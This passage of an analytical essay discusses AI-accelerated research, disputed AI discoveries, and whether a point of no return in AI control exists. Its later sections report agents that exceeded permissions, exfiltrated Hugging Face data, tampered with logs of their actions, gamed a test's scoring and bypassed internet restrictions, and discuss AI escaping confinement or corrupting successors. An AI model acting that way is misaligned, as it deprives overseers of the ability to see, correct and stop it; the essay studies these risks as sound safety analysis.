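An example shows why this could cause a sudden change. Suppose human effort starts at 100 and grows by 4% a year, while AI effort starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year. The total is 101 at the start, 114 after one year, 208 after two and more than 1,100 after three. AI makes little difference until it roughly matches people, and soon afterwards it does almost all the work.

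The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect the effects of AI to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners reorganised buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

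Defenders of rapid progress can reply that abundant intellectual work would speed up the later stages too. AI could choose more informative experiments, replace some with simulations and design robots that build factories. Those who expect slow adoption can answer that people and institutions cause much of the delay. A hospital has to retrain its staff and learn from experience with patients, and better advice from AI can shorten this only so far.

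The two sides are partly measuring different things: the speed of invention and the speed of adoption. A fixed delay in adoption postpones progress without reducing its pace. If inventions start to appear ten times as fast in 2030 and each takes 30 years to spread, new technologies will enter everyday use ten times as fast from 2060. Adoption can hold down the pace permanently only if there is also a limit on how many changes society can absorb at once. I find such a limit plausible for hospitals and power grids, but much less so for software.

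Slow adoption would not make human inventors necessary either. If hospitals take 30 years to adopt a new treatment, they will take about as long whether a person or a machine invented it.

### The enzyme system

CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, is an example of the delay between a discovery and its use. Researchers first noticed its unusual DNA repeats in 1987, others turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in 2023.

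On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding that resembles the 1987 step. The company wrote that Claude had made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein.

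The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claimed only the wider system, which it named ART, as a discovery. Human scientists carried out all the experiments, and ART's function is still unknown.

A few days later, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reported the doubts of a University of Copenhagen expert, who said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. The biologist, Mestre, said his team had studied the system for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning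 or had partly drawn on his team's work.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biology team had no access to such records. Mestre's team had not published its findings, so Anthropic's statement about published work does not contradict his account. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they would need evidence about Claude's training data, which they cannot inspect.

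In remarks that Anthropic released, the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and thought they merited further investigation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding preliminary and said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper.

If Claude found ART without help, it did in 21 hours a kind of search that would take an expert weeks or months. Those 21 hours are not comparable with Mestre's four years, because his team studied the system, while the agents only picked it out as a candidate. If Claude did draw on Mestre's work, the case is an example of a machine depending on human discoveries. Either way, people still have to do the laboratory work that could turn the finding into an invention. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders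 Validated in Lab Tests* likewise treats laboratory testing as what separates a convincing AI result from a viable discovery.

### The mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics is a better test of whether people still need to do the thinking, because a proof requires no laboratory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. These figures do not give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

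About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). This check can show that a proof is correct, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

Experts soon found mistakes in the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Together these make up about 2% of the collection, but that counts only the manuscripts in which somebody had already found a problem, so the true share could be much higher.

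Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era for mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), another mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

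The slowest step is now people checking and understanding the results. If one expert needed two weeks per manuscript, the whole collection would take almost 30 working years. Many experts can share the work, but few people know any one of these problems well. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers think the checking could take years.

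This matters for Good's condition, because people would also have to check a machine's advice on how to control it. A proof is about the easiest machine output to check, since every step is written down and a computer can often check it. Advice on controlling a machine would be harder to check, because it would rest partly on predictions of how the machine will behave, which no proof checker can confirm.

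Whether the manuscripts make human mathematicians unnecessary depends on what mathematics is for. An engineer who needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on a computer-checked proof that nobody understands. Mathematicians also want to know why it is true, partly because the reasons often lead to new methods and questions. Some of these manuscripts don't explain their proofs well, though a future model might.

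People may still find it harder to do useful research. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said the release had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. He is not a neutral observer, because he and Levent Alpöge have alleged that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. They made the allegation when the company announced in September that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI denied the allegation.

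Buckmaster and Alpöge also alleged that OpenAI had spent about $15 million on computing power for the solution. That would pay a researcher $150,000 a year for 100 years. If the figure is right, computing power for the hardest problems is still expensive enough that comparative advantage leaves mathematicians plenty to do. The average result in October presumably cost far less.

The disputes over ART and Navier–Stokes both concern whether an AI system used unpublished human work. Experts also told Scientific American that two earlier results from OpenAI's Astra model used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Human researchers also build on one another's ideas, so this does not make the results worthless. But if machines still benefit from new human ideas, people are still useful as inventors. The supply of those ideas could shrink, because some researchers now hesitate to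 discuss unpublished work or to use AI tools at all.

### Who decides what to invent?

People might stop inventing but still decide what machines should invent. In 1962 Good expected human scientists to take a smaller role rather than disappear. He wanted the machines to serve human beings, but that aim is too general to settle what to build. A town that wants fewer road deaths could have better brakes, slower cars or fewer journeys, and its residents may disagree about which they prefer.

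Choosing good questions is partly a skill, and machines may come to surpass people at it. Some of the questions in the October manuscripts were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

Deciding what to do about road deaths is different, because it also matters who has the right to decide. A machine might correctly predict which measure the residents would choose and invent everything they need for it. The residents would still have a reason to make the choice themselves, since they will have to live with it.

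## Is there a point of no return, and where would it lie?

People can keep deciding what machines should do only as long as they can stop machines they disagree with. A point of no return is the moment when people can no longer stop or reverse a process, whether or not they notice. One candidate is the day a machine understands itself well enough to improve itself.

### Minsky's threshold and the seed AI

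Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described such a threshold in *Scientific American* in September 1966. The magazine reprinted an extract fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need "at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process" and some ability to recognise an improvement, which Good had asked for in 1959. With a model of its own workings, the program could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. Minsky thought the programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin.

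*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes two sentences by Minsky that the extract omits. Minsky expected the phenomena that people associate with consciousness, intuition and intelligence to appear as the machine improves "both itself and its model of itself". He wrote that it was hard to say how close this threshold was, "but once it is crossed the world will not be the same".

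Minsky's threshold is the capacity for self-improvement, which he thought required self-understanding among other things. At the end of the extract, he leaves open whether people could then keep "some sort of control", and predicts only that the presence of superior minds would utterly change human activities and aspirations. A transformation that large doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped it, and the same is true of the changes that followed the printing press.

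By 1970 Minsky was bolder. Darrach (1970) quotes him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. The eight years ended in 1978 without such a machine, so Minsky, like Good, badly misjudged how hard the first one would be to build.

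Yudkowsky later coined the term "seed AI" for a machine at the start of this process. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes it as an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities, from which a recursively self-improving one would develop, and gives the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification. A seed AI would still need chips and electricity, and whoever supplies them can withhold them. Yampolskiy mentions a further objection, that only a machine already well beyond human ability could start the process, in which case the seed AI would have to be almost as capable as the system it led to.

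A program can also have its own complete code and work on it, yet soon stop improving. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. If someone applies it to itself, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%, to use illustrative figures, and after a few more passes it stops changing. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also become better at improving themselves, and he knew of none in 2015.

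### Four different thresholds

Discussions of a point of no return often merge four events that need not happen together:

- Improvement sustains itself, which in the growth models requires *r* above 1.
- Outsiders can no longer predict the outcome.
- People can no longer stop the process.
- People can no longer undo its effects on society.

Vinge treated several of them as one in 1993. In *Technological Singularity* he defines the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which is a claim about prediction. In the same passage he calls the change a runaway "beyond any hope of control", which is a claim about stopping it. His evidence for the limit on prediction came from science-fiction writers. They had once set their most extravagant futures millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" because careful extrapolation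 led to something unknowable much sooner.

A process can be unpredictable and still be easy to stop. In 1950 Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a new number, yet anybody in the room could have switched the computer off. Conversely, astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can do nothing to stop it. A process that is easy to stop may also be hard to undo. A logging company can stop felling trees in an afternoon, but an old forest takes centuries to grow back.

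Vinge's wall probably has no sharp position either. Suppose forecasters can see about five years ahead at the current rate of progress. If progress becomes ten times as fast, those five years of progress take six months, so forecasters can see only six months ahead. They know as much about technology as before but have less time to use that knowledge.

A system that people can't predict is harder to control, because they have to decide when to stop. Vinge thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, who would only have adjusted some parameters of a system that had never done anything remarkable. If he is right, they might be able to stop it but see no reason to until later.

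### Turing's atomic pile

Turing (1950) described the threshold at which a process sustains itself, in answer to the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He suggested that an idea put into a machine might be like a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. The disturbance dies away in a small pile but keeps growing in a large enough one. He thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them prompts on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

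If each idea prompts 0.9 further ideas, one idea leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 ideas, including the first. If each prompts 1.1, the total grows without limit. Near the threshold of 1, growth that stops and growth that doesn't look similar for a long time.

| Further ideas per idea | Total after 50 rounds | Total after 200 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 87 | 100 |
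| 1.01 | 66 | 639 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 1,281 | about 2 billion | no limit |

After 50 rounds, someone watching the 0.99 and 1.01 processes would see 40 ideas in one and 66 in the other, and might easily attribute the difference to luck. A self-improving system could therefore cross this threshold without any visible event. Turing described the comparison as one of several "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

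He also wrote that the disturbance in a large pile would very likely grow "until the whole pile is destroyed". But operators can reverse the crossing of the threshold by pushing rods of neutron-absorbing material into the pile, which brings the average below 1 again, and the reaction dies down. Fermi's team ran its reactor above the threshold in 1942 and then shut it down.

The team could do so because the reaction grew slowly. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, so a ten-minute delay would have multiplied it by 32. With prompt neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. A ten-second delay would then have allowed 100 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10³⁰, though no pile would have survived long enough to reach that.

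The same arithmetic applies to any dangerous quantity that doubles regularly. Suppose people need six months to stop a process once they decide to. If the quantity doubles every 4.5 months, as algorithmic efficiency does at the start of Chan and colleagues' projection, they must decide by the time it reaches about 40% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every two weeks, as efficiency does by the end of that projection, it doubles 13 times in six months. People must then decide by the time it reaches about one eight-thousandth of the dangerous level, when it may still look harmless. The last chance to stop therefore depends on how quickly people can act as well as on how quickly the machines improve. These figures only illustrate the principle, because efficiency is not itself a measure of danger.

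People can also stop the loop by doing nothing if they still have to approve each new training run. Yampolskiy calls development by scientists and AI together "indirect" recursive improvement, which people can always interrupt in this way. A fully automated loop continues until somebody intervenes, so one with *r* below 1 might be harder to stop than a loop with *r* above 1 that needs human approval every month.

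### What would make it irreversible?

Control rods work because, as Yudkowsky remarked, uranium does not try to push them back out. Several conditions could have the same effect as resistance in an AI system, and most of them do not require the machine to want anything.

The simplest candidate for a point of no return is the spread of copies outside the developer's control. Once a company has released a model's weights, or a thief has taken them, the company can shut down its own data centres but cannot delete the weights from other people's computers. Chan and colleagues worry about capable systems that keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to contain. If there were 1,000 such copies and investigators removed 99% of them, the remaining ten could number 1,000 again in less than seven weeks if they could double every week. But the copies need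 chips and electricity to multiply, and large models need a lot of both, so the owners of data centres can still do much to stop them if they know what to look for.

Chan and colleagues think wide distribution of AI could also help keep any one company or state from dominating the rest. They cite an estimate that openly available models lag the best closed ones by only four months. Keeping AI in few hands best preserves human control over the technology, but it could make it harder for people to keep one another in check.

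Stopping can be useless for one company or country if its rivals continue. Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government were terrified of the singularity, because automation brings such large advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets them first. A company that leads by six months and pauses for a year comes back six months behind if nobody else pauses. Vinge treated this as close to a law, but it depends on whether rivals can check on one another. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare tools for verifying agreements to slow AI progress, and to increase their oversight of the data centres that do automated research. Vinge also thought that people could still influence how the singularity starts, and compared it to an avalanche that small things can trigger.

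Dependence on AI systems makes them harder to switch off. The forum post *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* distinguishes a "soft" point of no return, which a commenter defines as the stage when people could in theory turn AI systems off but no longer have the geopolitical will to do so. The commenter objects that political will may be absent this year and return after a disaster, so its absence is hardly a point of no return. The objection is sound as long as the means of stopping still exist when the will returns. If a country closes the offices that did a job before AI took it over, a later government may want to switch the systems off but have nothing to replace them with.

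Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw a similar line. They consider disempowerment permanent when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself meet that standard, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technologies, so by this standard a society could change beyond recognition without passing a point of no return.

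A loss of expertise is harder to notice than the loss of an institution. Suppose 1,000 people can inspect the training of an advanced model, and 15% of them retire or lose their skills every year. If companies train no successors because AI does the work, about 440 will remain after five years. Getting back to 1,000 may take much longer than five years, because there will be fewer experts to teach beginners and the systems will have become more complicated.

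Finally, a system might resist correction. Vinge argued that nobody could confine a superhuman machine for long, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend three years planning an escape while a minute and a half passed outside. The extra time would be a great advantage, but only if there were a way out. Even a machine with no other connection to the outside can influence the people who read its answers, and a machine that communicates with nobody is of no use. Stricter confinement therefore makes a machine safer but less useful, and Vinge expected competition to favour less restricted machines.

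It is less clear that a capable system would try to escape. Sienicki and Sienicki recount the argument that resources and continued operation would help a system achieve almost any goal, but they stress that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Whether a system would do so depends on its goals and constraints.

Self-understanding could matter at this point, though a different kind from the one Minsky described. To resist correction, a system needs to know who checks its work, what records they read and what would make them intervene. It can know all this without understanding why its weights produce its behaviour. A system that did understand its own design might even be easier to control, if it explained the design to people and they could check the explanation.

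### Too late before anything happens

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the point of no return may come years before machines visibly take over. In Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the relevant date is the day when people who want to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He gives three examples:

- A developer has a superhuman system under confinement, but nobody knows how to give such a system acceptable goals. Other developers will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Their systems may need years to take over the world, but the outcome is already settled.
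- Fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy, and they improve faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that politicians will not slow them down.
- AI is unimpressive except at persuasion. People have used it to make public debate so partisan that no government will take other risks from AI seriously.

No machine has seized power in any of these cases. In the second and third, people could still physically turn everything off, but they have lost the ability to agree to do it. One could object that political will can return. That objection is harder to make against the first case, which leaves no time for anyone to change their mind.

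Kokotajlo quotes Ord, who had made the same point about risks to human survival in general. The effects of climate change, for instance, come long after the emissions, so people should focus on the time when they can still act rather than the time when the harm occurs.

Chan and colleagues write that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, which moves the date earlier still. In their projection, progress reaches ten times today's pace about 17 months after AI has taken over all AI research. For a safeguard that takes three years to be ready by then, work would have to begin about 19 months before full automation. After that it would be too late for this safeguard, though people could still do other things.

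This example suggests that there are many points of no return, one for each measure that people might take. A reader commenting on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* made a similar criticism with the example of a falling ball. Suppose the ball drops from 100 metres and hits the ground after about 4.5 seconds. A net that holds only if the ball is moving at less than 20 metres per second has to catch it within about two seconds. A stronger net that holds up to 30 metres per second has to catch it within about three. The ball would hit the ground at the same time in either case, but the point of no return depends on which net is available. Someone deciding how strong a net to buy therefore cannot start from the point of no return, because it depends on which net they buy.

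Kokotajlo agreed and said that his definition already refers to a particular group of people and the influence they have now. The reader also suggested that a pessimist should place most of the loss in the past, for example in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo answered that his point of no return is the moment when people lose most of their remaining influence, however much they may have lost before.

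His original post allows for a gradual loss over several years, perhaps one that has already begun. Suppose the chance that an international halt would succeed falls steadily from 90% to 10% over eight years. Any year picked as the point of no return would be an arbitrary cut-off. The practical conclusion does not depend on a date, because each year of waiting lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points.

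Kokotajlo evidently thinks people can still change the outcome. According to Lawfare, he and his co-authors have published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence so that its disruption does not outweigh its benefits.

### How automated research weakens oversight

Chan and colleagues describe how people might lose control of AI research without deciding to give it up. As AI systems do more of the work, researchers have fewer chances to notice problems, and over time fewer researchers have the expertise to recognise and fix them. AI systems could supervise one another, but nobody yet knows how to make this reliable, and the latest generations of systems have become harder to oversee. A system with the wrong aims could then "poison" the development of its successors or get around the measures meant to contain it.

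The volume of work AI systems do affects how likely people are to find harmful changes. Suppose the systems make 1,000 changes a week to the code and data that train the next model, ten of the changes are harmful, and people check 100 at random. They have about a 65% chance of checking at least one harmful change. If the systems make 10,000 changes, of which ten are still harmful, and people still check 100, the chance falls to about 10%. Reviewers who check a harmful change must also recognise that it is harmful.

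Automatic tests could offset some of this by directing reviewers to the most suspicious changes. Chan and colleagues also think that AI may speed up safety research, and that it may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would leave more time to respond. Whether oversight keeps up therefore depends on how much AI speeds up safety work compared with AI development. A company can help oversight keep up, for example by devoting more of its compute to checking, but that leaves less compute for getting ahead of its competitors.

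The early steps of this argument are better supported than the later ones. Companies report that AI now writes most of their code, and supervision by AI is an unsolved problem. The idea that a system would deliberately corrupt its successor is a conjecture about more capable machines. But a system could also pass on a flaw by accident. If a model that is slightly worse at detecting a certain kind of error checks the next model's training data, the next model could end up with the same flaw.

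To keep it possible to stop, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, placing independent auditors inside some of them, and developing ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They want companies to test and run some of the AI systems that do this research on isolated networks. They also warn that a government could abuse its new powers by slowing every company except a favourite. The measures have to be in place in advance because events would move faster than normal policymaking, and Chan and colleagues write that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

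### The incident and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Instead, agents communicated with one another, reached the internet without permission, took private information from Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

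In an investigation published in August, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, found that about 700 of the agents took part. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This fits a pattern as old as EURISKO, in which a program works on the measure of success instead of the task. The agents were also doing a hacking test, so their attack is less surprising than it would have been during ordinary work. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents improved themselves or established lasting copies elsewhere.

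The tampering is more worrying, because it targeted the means by which people find out what a system has done. It required some knowledge of the supervision but none of the agents' own weights. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. That delay of about a week is also a concern, because although it is short compared with the months it takes to train a model, it is long for software that can act in seconds. Chan and colleagues also refer to reports of incidents from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, so the problem is not confined to one company.

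Both companies then showed that they could interrupt their own work. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI's large run began, one of the company's agents again got past restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

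These pauses are good evidence that nobody had passed a point of no return by September 2026, at least in training inside these two companies. People were able to stop the chips, and the companies accepted a delay in a very competitive market. The pauses also count against Kokotajlo's second example, in which money makes slowing down politically impossible, because a serious incident was enough to change what the companies did. But the second OpenAI incident shows that stopping for a few weeks did not remove the problem.

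The pauses were also a fairly easy test. They were short, they covered only part of each company's work, and the systems ran on hardware the companies controlled. The company that owned the systems decided when to stop and when to start again, so the pauses did not show whether an outsider could have forced one, or how long that would have taken.
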